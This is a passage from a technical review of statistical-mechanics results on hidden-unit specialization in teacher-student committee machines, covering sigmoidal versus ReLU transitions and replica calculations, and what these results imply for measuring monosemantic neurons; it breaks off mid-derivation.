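# Specialization transitions in teacher-student committee machines and what they say about monosemantic units

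## The teacher-student committee machine and two meanings of a specialized unit

A committee machine is a neural network with one layer of hidden units. The output adds up their responses with fixed, equal weights, and training changes only the connections from the input to the hidden units. The name dates from the 1960s, when each unit gave a yes-or-no answer and the majority decided the output. Physicists took up the model in the early 1990s because it is about the simplest network with a hidden layer, and because they could get definite answers about large versions of it using statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of a magnet or a gas from its many interacting parts.

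The teacher-student setup uses two committee machines. The teacher has fixed weights and only labels examples, and the student trains on those examples. Because the researcher knows the teacher's weights, they can inspect each of the student's hidden units after training and see which part of the teacher, if any, it has come to match. Researchers can't do this for a network trained on photographs or text, because they have no known teacher to compare it with.

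This line of work begins with *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* (1992), in which Schwarze and Hertz calculated that with few examples the student is in a symmetric state, where its hidden units are all alike. With enough examples, it passes to a state with specialized units, and its error on new inputs drops abruptly. In *Generalization in large committee machines* (1993), Hertz and Schwarze found that the symmetric state stays metastable for arbitrarily large training sets, meaning that training can get stuck in it although a better state exists. These machines had yes-or-no units, which do not suit gradient descent. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz used backpropagation to train a smooth version with three hidden units. They found much the same split over 50 runs, with some students stuck in the symmetric state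 and others close to the teacher. Most later work uses smooth or piecewise linear units, and the network is then called a soft committee machine.

### The model

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, give a clear version of the set-up. An input ξ is a list of N numbers. The student has K hidden units, and unit k has a weight vector wₖ, also of N numbers. Its output is

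σ(ξ) = (1/√K) · Σₖ g(xₖ), with xₖ = wₖ·ξ/√N.

The teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors bₘ, and its output is

τ(ξ) = (1/√M) · Σₘ g(yₘ), with yₘ = bₘ·ξ/√N.

In most of the literature, the activation function g is either an S-shaped curve, usually the error function erf(x/√2), or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is zero for negative x and equal to x otherwise. The teacher's vectors are orthogonal to one another, and every vector in both networks has length √N. Dividing by √N makes the teacher vectors orthonormal, and the direction of each is a "teacher feature". In the standard case K = M, so a perfect student exists. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr acknowledge in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* that fixing the student's vector lengths in advance builds considerable prior knowledge of the rule into the student.

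The input components are independent, with mean zero and variance one, for example Gaussian noise. The error on a single input is ½(σ − τ)². Its average over the P training examples is the training error, and its average over fresh inputs is the generalization error, ε_g.

Most of the calculations assume that training ends at a set of weights with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the sum of the errors on all P examples, rather than following a particular training algorithm. Oostwal and colleagues describe how gradient descent with random noise added at every step would lead to this distribution. The "training temperature" 1/β sets the size of the noise. When β is high, the noise is small and the student fits its examples closely. As β approaches zero, the noise overwhelms the examples unless there are very many of them. The distribution describes where training settles if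 it runs long enough, which can take a very long time if the student gets stuck in a metastable state.

Larger networks need more examples, so this report measures the amount of data by α = P/(NK), the number of training examples per adjustable weight. Schwarze and Hertz also measure it this way, as do Afanah and Rosenow (2026) in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*. Biehl and colleagues and Oostwal and colleagues use α for βP/(NK), which is αβ in this report's notation. For example, a student with 4 units and 1,000 inputs that trains on 40,000 examples at β = 0.1 has α = 10 by this report's definition and α = 1 by theirs.

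### Why a few overlaps describe the whole network

A student with 4 units and 1,000 inputs has 4,000 weights. Its error can be predicted from just 22 numbers that describe those weights, and usually from three.

The reason lies in the quantities xₖ and yₘ. Each is a sum of N small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem they become jointly Gaussian when N is large, whatever the distribution of the individual input components. Jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero have no properties beyond their variances and covariances. The generalization error is an average over these variables alone, because the input enters both outputs only through them. It follows that ε_g depends only on the covariances, and these are the overlaps between weight vectors:

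- Rₖₘ = wₖ·bₘ/N, between student unit k and teacher unit m;
- Qⱼₖ = wⱼ·wₖ/N, between two student units.

With all lengths fixed, an overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Four student and four teacher units have 16 student-teacher overlaps and 6 overlaps between pairs of student units, which makes 22. Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters.

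The theory then usually assumes that the student units, though they may differ in which teacher unit they resemble, all follow one pattern. Each has overlap R with its own teacher unit, S with every other teacher unit, and C with every other student unit. For the error-function activation, Biehl and colleagues obtain

ε_g = 1/3 + ((K − 1)/π) · [arcsin(C/2) − 2 arcsin(S/2)] − (2/π) · arcsin(R/2).

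The formula gives an error of zero for a perfect student (R = 1, S = C = 0) and 1/3 for a random student (R = S = C = 0).

With K = 4, suppose every student unit has an overlap of 0.25 with each of the four teacher units and no overlap with the other student units. No student unit has specialized, since each matches all four teacher units equally. Yet the formula gives an error of about 0.014, less than a twentieth of the random student's. The error is small because the four student vectors have the same sum as the four teacher vectors, so the student reproduces the part of the teacher's output that is linear in the input. The remaining error comes from the nonlinear part. If g were linear, the error would be zero and specialization would bring no benefit, since only the sum of the weight vectors would affect the output. A network can therefore predict rather well before any of its units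 specializes, so a low error alone is poor evidence about what its units represent.

### Swapping hidden units

Because the output is a plain sum over the hidden units, swapping two of the student's units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. A student with four units can be arranged in 24 ways, all with identical outputs and identical errors on any data. If one arrangement matches the teacher perfectly, all 24 do, so the examples provide no basis for pairing a given teacher unit with student unit 1 rather than student unit 3.

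The student can reflect that symmetry or break it. In the permutation-symmetric state, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit, so R = S. Afanah and Rosenow describe these units as statistically equivalent, each carrying only averaged information about the teacher. In the specialized state, each student unit has a distinct overlap with one particular teacher unit. The pairing is arbitrary, set by the starting point and the noise, and the theorist numbers the student units afterwards so that paired units share a number.

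The difference Δ = R − S measures how far the student has specialized. It is zero in the symmetric state and reaches 1 when every student unit coincides with its partner. It is negative when each student unit overlaps less with one teacher unit than with the others, which it overlaps equally. Oostwal and colleagues found that such states matter for ReLU networks. Biehl and colleagues define Δ as the absolute value of R − S, which does not distinguish negative values from positive ones.

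### Monosemantic and polysemantic units

Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have their own terms for what a unit represents. A monosemantic neuron corresponds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) repeats the stock example of a polysemantic neuron, one in an image network that is active for both cats and cars. The review says the distinction matters to researchers because, if all neurons were monosemantic, understanding a network would be as tractable as characterizing each neuron and its connections.

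"Feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions without committing to any, though they lean towards properties of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They treat features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. The committee machine avoids the difficulty because its features are defined as the teacher's weight vectors. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) argue that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines input features that are independent random variables and do not interact in producing the data. The committee machine's features meet these conditions, since the projections of a Gaussian input onto orthonormal teacher vectors are independent and the teacher only adds up their separate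 effects. By this standard, the units of the permutation-symmetric state are about as polysemantic as possible.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage and colleagues use the term for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, but if each is rarely present, the interference seldom does harm, and the network can represent many more of them. Where the features outnumber the neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Researchers now disagree about how much of the mixing in large networks comes from superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its standard examples.

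The symmetric state of a committee machine with K = M has a different origin. The student has as many units as there are features, and the inputs are dense, so every feature is present to some degree in every example. The student's units are mixed because it has not yet had enough data to tell the teacher's units apart. (Superposition can occur when the student has fewer units than the teacher.) Any claim that the specialization transition explains monosemantic units must therefore allow for neurons being polysemantic for more than one reason.

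Rotation is another such reason. Suppose four student units have these overlaps with four teacher features: (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The four student vectors are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the features. Scherlis and colleagues define the "capacity" of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the layer devotes to it, computed from squared dot products between the features' embedding vectors. Here every feature has the full capacity of 1 and there is no superposition, yet each unit mixes all four features equally. Capacity does not measure this mixing, because it stays the same when the whole set of vectors rotates.

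The activation function affects whether training pushes hidden units towards individual features. With squared activations, which Scherlis and colleagues use in their model, rotating the hidden units leaves the summed output unchanged, so the error gives the units no such push. With an error-function or ReLU activation, the only remaining symmetry is the exchange of units. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that an activation function singles out the directions of individual neurons. This makes alignment with features possible but does not guarantee it.

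### Measuring how specialized a unit is

One can ask two different things about a unit: where its weights point, and when it fires.

The weight measure is the fraction of a unit's squared weight length that lies along its best feature. In the committee machine, this is the squared overlap with that feature. A student unit that has an overlap of 0.5 with each of four orthonormal teacher features has four squared overlaps of 0.25, which add up to 1. Its best feature therefore accounts for 25% of the total, the lowest share possible with four features. For a unit with overlaps of 0.9, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, the largest squared overlap is 0.81, and the best feature accounts for about 81% of the total.

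The activation measure is how selectively a unit responds to a single feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) present each feature alone at unit strength and divide the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They call a neuron monosemantic if the result exceeds 0.999. A ReLU unit without a bias responds to a lone feature in proportion to their overlap, so the first example unit scores 0.5/2, or 25%, and the second scores 0.9/1.65, or 55%. The second unit is therefore only moderately selective by this measure, even though its weights look well specialized.

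A bias, which the standard committee machine lacks, can change that without altering the weights. Subtracting 0.3 from the second unit's input, on a scale where a perfectly aligned unit receives 1, makes its responses 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Its activation score is then 100%, while its weight score is still 81%. Much the same happened in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, where the monosemantic neurons were the ones with moderately negative biases.

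When part of a student's weight vector lies along no teacher feature, the weight measure depends on whether one divides by the vector's full squared length or only by the part that falls on teacher features. The four units below show how much the answers can differ. The last row uses K = 100 and Δ = 0.3 in Afanah and Rosenow's result for wide ReLU committees, that S is about (1 − Δ)/K.

| Overlaps of the unit | Best feature's share of squared length | Best feature's share of total squared overlap | Activation share, ReLU without bias |
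|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 with each of 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 with each of 4 | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 with one, 0.25 with 3 | 81% | 81% | 55% |
| 0.307 with one, 0.007 with 99 | 9% | 95% | 31% |

The unit in the last row is clearly more aligned with one teacher feature than with the others, though nine tenths of its weight vector is still unrelated to any of them. It seems fair to call the unit specialized, but a stretch to call it monosemantic. In a wide network, a Δ above zero is therefore weaker evidence of monosemanticity than it sounds.

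*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of measure to the same trained networks. The data come in clusters, each with a mean that identifies it and a "predictive direction" along which the target varies within that cluster. The weight score is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weight vector and the plane of one cluster's two directions. A neuron counts as specialized if this score is at least 0.9, which means that at least 81% of the weight vector's squared length lies in the plane. The activation score is the neuron's mean squared activation on its own cluster divided by the sum of its mean squared activations on every cluster, and a neuron counts as monosemantic if this score exceeds one half. The paper found that many specialized neurons were monosemantic, but that specialization did not guarantee it.

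In their set-up, a neuron can be specialized by its weights but not by its activations. Inputs from all 25 clusters vary equally along any one cluster's predictive direction. A bias-free ReLU neuron pointing exactly along that direction would have a perfect weight score of 1, but it would fire just as strongly for the other 24 clusters, so its activation score would be 1/25.

The committee machine's Gaussian inputs have some component along every teacher feature, so no feature is ever simply present or absent, and a ReLU unit fires on half of all inputs whether or not it has specialized. The nearest equivalent to an activation measure for student unit k is the fraction of the variance of xₖ that comes from teacher feature m. This fraction is the squared overlap Rₖₘ², which is also the weight measure. The two measures agree because of the inputs the model assumes, so their agreement cannot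 be assumed to hold for data in which features are sparse or come in clusters.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons in language models by yet another criterion, which is what a neuron contributes to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. This distinction doesn't arise in the committee machine, because every hidden unit adds to the same single number with the same weight.

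### The question for the model

In the model, Δ is a definite function of α, β and the activation function, so we can calculate the α at which it leaves zero and whether it grows smoothly or jumps. The rise of Δ with the amount of data would help explain when units in other networks become monosemantic only if two further conditions held. First, a larger Δ would have to mean that a unit is selective in its activations as well as its weights, on data less convenient than Gaussian noise. Second, a shortage of examples would have to be what keeps real units mixed, at least sometimes, although a shortage of units or an unlucky start to training could have the same effect.

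## High-temperature calculations of when units specialize and how abruptly

The amount of data at which Δ becomes nonzero is easiest to calculate when the training temperature is very high, with β close to zero. Biehl and colleagues did this in 1998 for error-function units, and Oostwal and colleagues in 2019 for ReLU units. In both cases the problem reduces to minimizing one function of three overlaps, R, S and C.

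### Error against entropy

When β is tiny, a single example barely changes the probability, proportional to exp(−βE), that training ends at a given set of weights. Training therefore only has an effect if the number of examples, P, grows in proportion to 1/β. With that many examples, the summed error E is nearly P times the generalization error, and it no longer matters which examples the training set contains. The annealed approximation, which averages the probabilities over all possible training sets before taking their logarithm, therefore becomes exact as β approaches zero.

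Since ε_g depends only on the overlaps, all weight settings with the same R, S and C are equally likely. The chance of finding the student with those overlaps is the probability of one such setting times the number of them. Write that number (strictly, a volume) as exp(Ns), where s is the entropy. With P = αNK, the chance is proportional to exp(−Nf), where

f = αβ · K · ε_g − s.

Here f is the free energy, up to a constant factor. Because N is large, even a small difference in f makes one set of overlaps overwhelmingly more likely than another, so the student ends up with the overlaps that minimize f. More data increases the weight on the error but does not change the entropy.

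The entropy follows from geometry. Each student vector is the sum of a part that lies along the teacher vectors and a remainder at right angles to all of them. R and S fix the first part, so only the remainders can vary. The overlap between two remainders is the overlap between the full vectors minus the overlap between their fixed parts. These overlaps form a K × K matrix with 1 − R² − (K − 1)S² on the diagonal and C − 2RS − (K − 2)S² elsewhere. A single remainder of squared length G can point anywhere on a sphere in about N dimensions, and the volume available to it grows as G to the power N/2. For K remainders, the determinant of the matrix replaces G, so s is half the logarithm of that determinant.

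A matrix with one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else has only two distinct eigenvalues. The eigenvalue for the sum of the student units is 1 + (K − 1)C − (R + (K − 1)S)². The eigenvalue for differences between units is 1 − C − (R − S)², and it occurs K − 1 times. Multiplying them all together and taking half the logarithm gives

s = ½ ln[1 + (K − 1)C − (R + (K − 1)S)²] + ((K − 1)/2) · ln[1 − C − (R − S)²].

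Biehl and colleagues reach the same formula through an integral over all weights. The activation function appears nowhere in it.

For one student unit and one teacher unit, s = ½ ln(1 − R²). With 1,000 inputs, weight vectors that have an overlap of 0.5 with the teacher are therefore more than 10⁶² times rarer than vectors that have none. The student learns nothing until the examples favor the overlapping vectors strongly enough to offset a factor of that size.

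### Why little data leaves the units alike

With no data, only the entropy matters, and it is highest at R = S = C = 0, where the student's vectors are unrelated to the teacher's and to each other. With some examples, the student can lower its error with the least loss of entropy by making the sum of its vectors match the sum of the teacher's, because this affects only the first logarithm, which enters the entropy once, while specialization affects the second, which enters K − 1 times.

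For error-function units and large K, Biehl and colleagues find that KS = x/(x + π) in the symmetric state, where x = βP/N. If K = 100 and x = 28, KS is about 0.9 and the error has fallen from 0.333 to about 0.033. At that point αβ, the number of examples per weight times β, is only 0.28. The specialized state does not exist until αβ reaches about 61, which requires over 200 times as much data at the same β.

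By then the symmetric student's error has leveled off at 1/3 − 1/π, or about 0.015, so specialization can reduce it by at most that much. Specializing would also lower the entropy of nearly all the student's weights. The units stay alike because the symmetric solution is nearly as accurate and far more common among possible weight settings.

### Sigmoidal units jump

Biehl and colleagues minimized f numerically for networks of different sizes. The table gives their thresholds as values of αβ.

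| Hidden units | Specialized state first appears | Specialized state has the lower free energy | Symmetric state stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| K = 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| K large | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

With two hidden units, the transition is continuous. Δ grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the threshold, and the learning curve has a kink but no gap. With three or more, the transition is first-order, meaning Δ jumps. The symmetric state can then persist after it has stopped being the best one, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

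K = 2 is special because each student unit has one partner and one other teacher unit, so exchanging R and S only relabels the pairs, and the free energy is the same for Δ and −Δ. With K = 3, each unit has one partner and two others, so positive and negative Δ are not equivalent.

For large K, Biehl and colleagues' equation for Δ gives the size of the jump. The specialized state first appears with Δ at about 0.6. When it comes to have the lowest free energy, at αβ = 69.1, Δ is about 0.755. Since R is close to Δ in a wide network, the share of each unit's squared weight length that lies along its partner jumps from almost zero to 57%. The error falls only from 0.015 to 0.009.

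In practice, a student may not make this jump when the theory first allows it. With 100 hidden units, the symmetric state remains locally stable until αβ is about 1,260, roughly 18 times the value at which specialization becomes preferable. Oostwal and colleagues later found that when the symmetric state does lose its stability, a state with negative Δ, which the 1998 paper had missed, replaces it. This state also generalizes poorly and persists however much data there is.

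Biehl and colleagues checked the theory with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw weight settings at random with the probabilities that the theory assumes. They used 50 inputs and β = 0.8, and ran each simulation for 50,000 steps before measuring overlaps for another 50,000. With four hidden units, the student-teacher overlaps had a single peak at αβ = 30 and two separate peaks at αβ = 60. The peak at small overlaps was three times as heavy as the one at large overlaps, as expected if each student unit overlaps strongly with one teacher unit and weakly with the other three. This supports the assumption that all units follow the same pattern, at least in a small network. At αβ = 60, there were 15,000 examples for 200 weights, so the simulations also used plentiful data.

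### ReLU units specialize gradually

Oostwal and colleagues put the ReLU error into the same free energy and found a continuous transition for every K they examined. It occurs at αβ ≈ 6.1 for K = 2, 6.2 for K = 10, and 2π ≈ 6.28 in the limit of large K. Before the transition, the error of a large network plateaus at 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091.

For large K one can do the whole calculation by hand. The sum of the student vectors has already matched the teacher's, so S = (1 − Δ)/K and C is negligible. Only Δ remains, and the free energy divided by K is

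αβ · {1/2 − 1/4 − [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ · arcsin Δ]/(2π)} − ½ ln(1 − Δ²).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

Δ/(1 − Δ²) = αβ · arcsin(Δ)/(2π).

Δ = 0 always solves this equation. When Δ is small, the left side is close to Δ and the right side is close to αβ · Δ/(2π), so a nonzero solution branches off from Δ = 0 at αβ = 2π. We can trace this branch by choosing a value of Δ and solving for αβ. For Δ = 0.5, the left side is 2/3 and arcsin(0.5) is π/6, which gives αβ = 8.

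| αβ | Δ | Share of squared weight length along the partner | Generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6.28 | 0 | close to 0 | 0.091 |
| 6.8 | 0.3 | 9% | 0.084 |
| 8.0 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.071 |
| 11.1 | 0.7 | 49% | 0.050 |
| 26.6 | 0.9 | 81% | 0.020 |
| 219 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.002 |

Δ rises steeply at first, reaching a third with only 10% more data than the threshold, and then more slowly. A unit needs more than four times the threshold amount before 81% of its squared length lies along one feature. The activation measure of Jermyn and colleagues is stricter. For a wide committee of ReLU units without biases, the share of a unit's response that comes from its best feature is approximately Δ, so their cutoff of 0.999 requires αβ ≈ 2,060, about 330 times the data at which specialization begins. In this model, then, units begin to differ at the transition but become monosemantic in the strict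 sense only with far more data.

The threshold for sigmoidal units is 11 times higher than for ReLU units, but Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, because rescaling an activation function moves its threshold. Multiplying each threshold by the error that remains on the plateau cancels the scale and gives about 1.04 for the error function and 0.57 for ReLU, a factor of less than two. Most of the apparent difference arises because the error function is closer to a straight line over typical inputs, which leaves less for specialization to improve.

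In a second ReLU solution, each student unit points away from its partner, so their overlap R is negative. R approaches −1 as the data increase. This solution works because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). The reversed unit supplies max(0, −x), and the other units, each with a small positive overlap of about 2/K, together supply x. For finite K, this solution is a local minimum with slightly higher error than the first. As K grows, the difference vanishes, and both solutions generalize perfectly in the limit of unlimited data.

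Measures of monosemanticity disagree about the reversed units. By its weights, such a unit belongs almost entirely to one teacher feature. But when that feature is presented alone at unit strength, the unit does not activate, while it responds weakly and equally to each of the K − 1 others. The activation measure therefore scores it 1/(K − 1), as if it were maximally polysemantic. Inputs in the committee machine take both signs, however, and the unit does track its feature when the feature is negative. Whether reversed units arise in ordinary training is a separate question. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), which follows specialization during training, finds the same ambiguity of sign for ReLU, but its student neurons end up correctly aligned when the output weights are fixed.

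Oostwal and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 inputs, four hidden units and β = 1. At 24 examples per weight, ReLU students settled into one of two states with similar errors, one with a few large positive overlaps and the other with many negative ones. For sigmoidal students, the two states had clearly different errors. They started each run with a slight bias towards one state or the other because waiting for the network to visit both would have taken too long. The runs confirm that both states last for thousands of steps, but not which one a student would reach from a random start. A network with 50 inputs is also too small to show whether a change is a true jump or a steep rise.

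### Why the activation function decides

The difference between the two activation functions comes from their nonlinear parts. The Hermite expansion splits any reasonable activation function into constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts that are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. We write aₙ for the mean square of the part of degree n. If two units receive inputs with correlation ρ, their parts of degree n have correlation ρⁿ.

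In a wide committee, a student unit's input has a correlation of about Δ with its partner's and (1 − Δ)/K with that of each of the other teacher units. For the linear part these contributions add up to 1 whatever Δ is, so specialization gains nothing there. For higher degrees, the many small overlaps contribute almost nothing, because raising 1/K to a power of two or more makes it negligible even when K terms add up. Only the partner counts, and the error is

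ε_g = a₂(1 − Δ²) + a₃(1 − Δ³) + a₄(1 − Δ⁴) + …

The entropy cost, −½ ln(1 − Δ²), begins as ½Δ² + ¼Δ⁴. For small Δ, the free energy divided by K is therefore a constant plus

(½ − αβ·a₂)Δ² − αβ·a₃Δ³ + (¼ − αβ·a₄)Δ⁴.

ReLU is x/2 + |x|/2. Its nonlinear part is even, so a₃ is zero, and a₂ is 1/(4π). The Δ² coefficient turns negative at αβ = 2π, while the Δ⁴ coefficient is still positive, so the minimum moves away from Δ = 0 gradually.

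The error function is odd, so a₂ is zero and the first coefficient stays at ½ no matter how much data there is. A slight specialization therefore always reduces the entropy by more than it reduces the error term, which makes the symmetric student a local minimum of the free energy. At αβ = 69.1, moving from Δ = 0 to 0.1 reduces the entropy by 0.0050 and the error term by 0.0009. Moving from Δ = 0 to 0.755 reduces both by 0.42, so the student jumps between these two states at this αβ.

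At finite K, the argument needs a correction because the overlaps in the symmetric state are about 1/K, not zero. With this correction, the symmetric state does become unstable for the error function, at αβ = 4πK. This gives 62.8 for K = 5, in agreement with the numerical result. For ReLU with three or more units, the correction adds a small Δ³ term, which implies a small jump in Δ. The jump is only about 0.03 with ten units, so "continuous" is a fair description of the transition, though it is strictly correct only for K = 2 and in the limit of large K.

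GELU is a good test of the argument because it is neither sigmoidal nor exactly ReLU. It is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis* (Richert, Straat and colleagues, 2023) reports a continuous transition for every steepness of the curve. Since GELU is not convex, this rules out convexity as the explanation for ReLU's continuous transition. GELU's nonlinear part is even, however, as the expansion requires. The expansion also predicts the threshold, 1/(2a₂), which is 5.585 for GELU at its standard steepness, and the paper reports 5.58.

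Adding even a small share of the error function to GELU made the transition discontinuous. The mixture still has a quadratic part, so an error gain that begins at Δ² does not guarantee a continuous transition. The cubic part must also vanish, because otherwise the Δ³ term creates a second minimum away from zero before the symmetric state becomes unstable.

The same distinction appears in a problem without a teacher. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks*, calculated when permutation symmetry breaks among the networks that can store a given set of examples. They found a continuous transition for ReLU and quadratic units and a jump for the error function and other odd functions. With their counterexample, erf(x) + 0.05x², the network jumps at a load of 3.57, although its symmetric state would become unstable only at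 about 7.09. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies the best performance that any learner could achieve in much wider networks. It also finds a transition that is continuous for some activation functions, abrupt for others and absent for others still.

Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, used Hermite expansions to handle activation functions that have no convenient formula for the error. Ten terms were enough to reproduce the exact results for the error function, ReLU and GELU with small errors. The errors were largest for ReLU, because its sharp corner requires high-degree terms. The paper studies training with a fresh example at every step, so it does not test the order of the equilibrium transition.

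According to the expansion, adding a bias to a ReLU makes the transition first-order, because moving the ReLU's corner away from zero gives it a cubic part. If teacher and student share a fixed bias, the large-K formula gives a jump in Δ of only about 0.03 for a bias of −0.3, and about 0.3 for a bias of −1. The monosemantic neurons in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues had negative biases, so units like theirs may not emerge smoothly even though they are ReLUs.

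### What the high-temperature limit leaves out

Data and temperature enter these results only through the product αβ. At β = 0.01, the ReLU threshold of αβ = 2π corresponds to about 630 examples per weight, and that number grows as β falls. People who train networks normally use much less noise and far fewer examples, so for them 2π is at best a rough guide. The difference between the two activation functions appears to persist at lower temperatures. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (1999), found a first-order transition for the error function at any training temperature, and Afanah and Rosenow found a continuous one for ReLU, with a small correction to the threshold.

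A more serious limitation is that the training error equals the generalization error at high temperature, which rules out overfitting. In a real network, hidden units could become different by fitting peculiarities of the training sample, without any of them aligning with a teacher feature. At high temperature those peculiarities average out, so units can differ only by aligning with different parts of the teacher. Distinct units are therefore meaningful in this limit, but a researcher looking at a trained network cannot take that for granted. In the simulations at β = 1, the training error is already systematically below the generalization error.

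The free energy also does not depend on time, so it gives the depth of each minimum but cannot predict how long a student takes to leave a shallow one or describe the plateaus that occur during gradient descent.

The calculations assume that all units share the same R and S, so the units specialize together and to the same degree. Oostwal and colleagues checked that their solutions are stable against small departures from this pattern, but they expect that large networks also have partially specialized states, in which groups of units align with the teacher to different extents. These equations therefore cannot describe a layer in which some neurons are monosemantic while others remain mixed.

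## Replica calculations at realistic training temperatures

Overfitting cannot occur in the high-temperature limit. At lower temperatures, where the student fits its examples closely, calculations rely on the replica method, which physicists developed for spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. Two recent papers apply this method to ReLU units and appear to disagree. One finds a continuous transition at every temperature, while the other finds that the transition becomes a jump when the noise is low enough.

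### Comparing copies of the student

For a given training set, the partition function Z is the sum of exp(−βE) over all possible student weights. Its logarithm gives the free energy, from which the typical overlaps follow. In a large network, ln Z per weight is nearly the same for every training set, so its average describes the typical case. Z varies enormously between training sets, and a few unusual ones dominate its average, so the annealed approximation, which averages Z before taking the logarithm, is accurate only when β is close to zero.

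Averaging the logarithm directly is hard. The replica method replaces it with an average of powers of Z:

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the student trained on the same examples. The copies don't interact, but averaging over training sets correlates them, because an unusual training set pulls them all in the same direction. Theorists compute the average for whole n and then let n go to zero, assuming without a general proof that the formula also holds for fractional n.

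Let q be the overlap between a hidden unit in one copy and the unit with the same number in another copy, and let p be its overlap with the other copy's remaining units. The difference δ = q − p measures how strongly the training set fixes the direction of individual units, whether or not that direction is related to the teacher.

With Δ and δ together, one can divide up a unit's weights. Averaging a unit's weight vector over many copies leaves only what the copies share. If the vector has length 1 and the network is wide, its squared length has three parts:

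- Δ² lies along the unit's partner in the teacher.
- δ − Δ² is the same in every copy but does not lie along the partner, so it reflects the particular training sample.
- 1 − δ varies from copy to copy, so the examples have not determined it.

Δ and δ are both zero in the permutation-symmetric state and both positive in the specialized state. A memorization state is also possible, in which Δ is zero but δ is positive, so the units differ only because of the sample. Afanah and Rosenow find that δ = Δ² as β approaches zero, so the sample-specific part vanishes, as it should in a limit without overfitting.

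All calculations below assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies has the same overlaps. The assumption fails when the well-fitting weights form many separate clusters, since two copies may then lie in the same cluster or in different ones.

### Threshold and sigmoidal units

Schwarze and Hertz found in 1993 that a student with threshold units stays symmetric, and its error levels off, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs N. The student specializes only when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights NK, and it does so through a first-order transition. The annealed approximation gives the right sequence of states but puts the transitions at quite different values of α. It also doesn't show that training noise lowers the error of the symmetric state. In Monte Carlo simulations with 99 inputs and weights of ±1, students at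 low temperature stayed in the symmetric state past the predicted transition. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Ahr and colleagues did the corresponding calculation for error-function units in 1999. As β goes to infinity, the student jumps from the plateau to perfect generalization at α = 1, where there are as many examples as weights. They attribute this to the networks' smooth output. Each example gives an equation for the weights, whereas the yes-or-no output of a threshold unit gives only an inequality.

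The same calculation contains an early version of the memorization state. Among students that have not specialized, δ jumps from zero to a positive value at a second, larger α (α ≈ 6.18 for β = 100, 139 for β = 10 and 489 for β = 5), while Δ remains zero. The training error rises slightly at that point and the generalization error does not change. Ahr and colleagues suspected that replica symmetry might fail there, because it was known to fail at the corresponding transition for threshold units.

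The paper also compares the theory with stochastic gradient descent in a network with 150 inputs, 10 hidden units and five examples per weight. The student passed through plateaus during training, and at learning rates below about 2, the pairs of training and generalization errors on these plateaus fell close to the theoretical curves. The paper's explanation is that it is enough for all weights with the same training error to be equally likely to turn up, even if they don't follow the exact distribution exp(−βE). This argument does not establish how much data gradient descent needs before it specializes, and according to the paper, the theoretical threshold is unlikely to carry over.

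### ReLU units with weight vectors of fixed length

Afanah and Rosenow keep each student vector at the teacher's length, as most of the earlier papers do, and take K to be large but much smaller than N. Their equations are easier to read with a shorthand for the error of a network whose units have overlap x with their partners:

ε(x) = 1/4 − [√(1 − x²) + x · arcsin x]/(2π).

The generalization error is ε(Δ). The error that one copy would make if another copy were its teacher is ε(δ). In equilibrium, Δ and δ satisfy

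Δ/(1 − δ) = α · arcsin(Δ) / (2π[1/β + ε(δ)]),

(δ − Δ²)/(1 − δ)² = α · arcsin(δ) · [2ε(Δ) − ε(δ)] / (2π[1/β + ε(δ)]²).

The first equation is the high-temperature condition for Δ with a higher effective temperature, 1/β + ε(δ) instead of 1/β. The extra term arises because copies that fit the same data still disagree about new inputs, and this uncertainty acts like additional noise. At the onset of specialization, Δ and δ are both small and ε(0) is the plateau error of 0.091, so the threshold is

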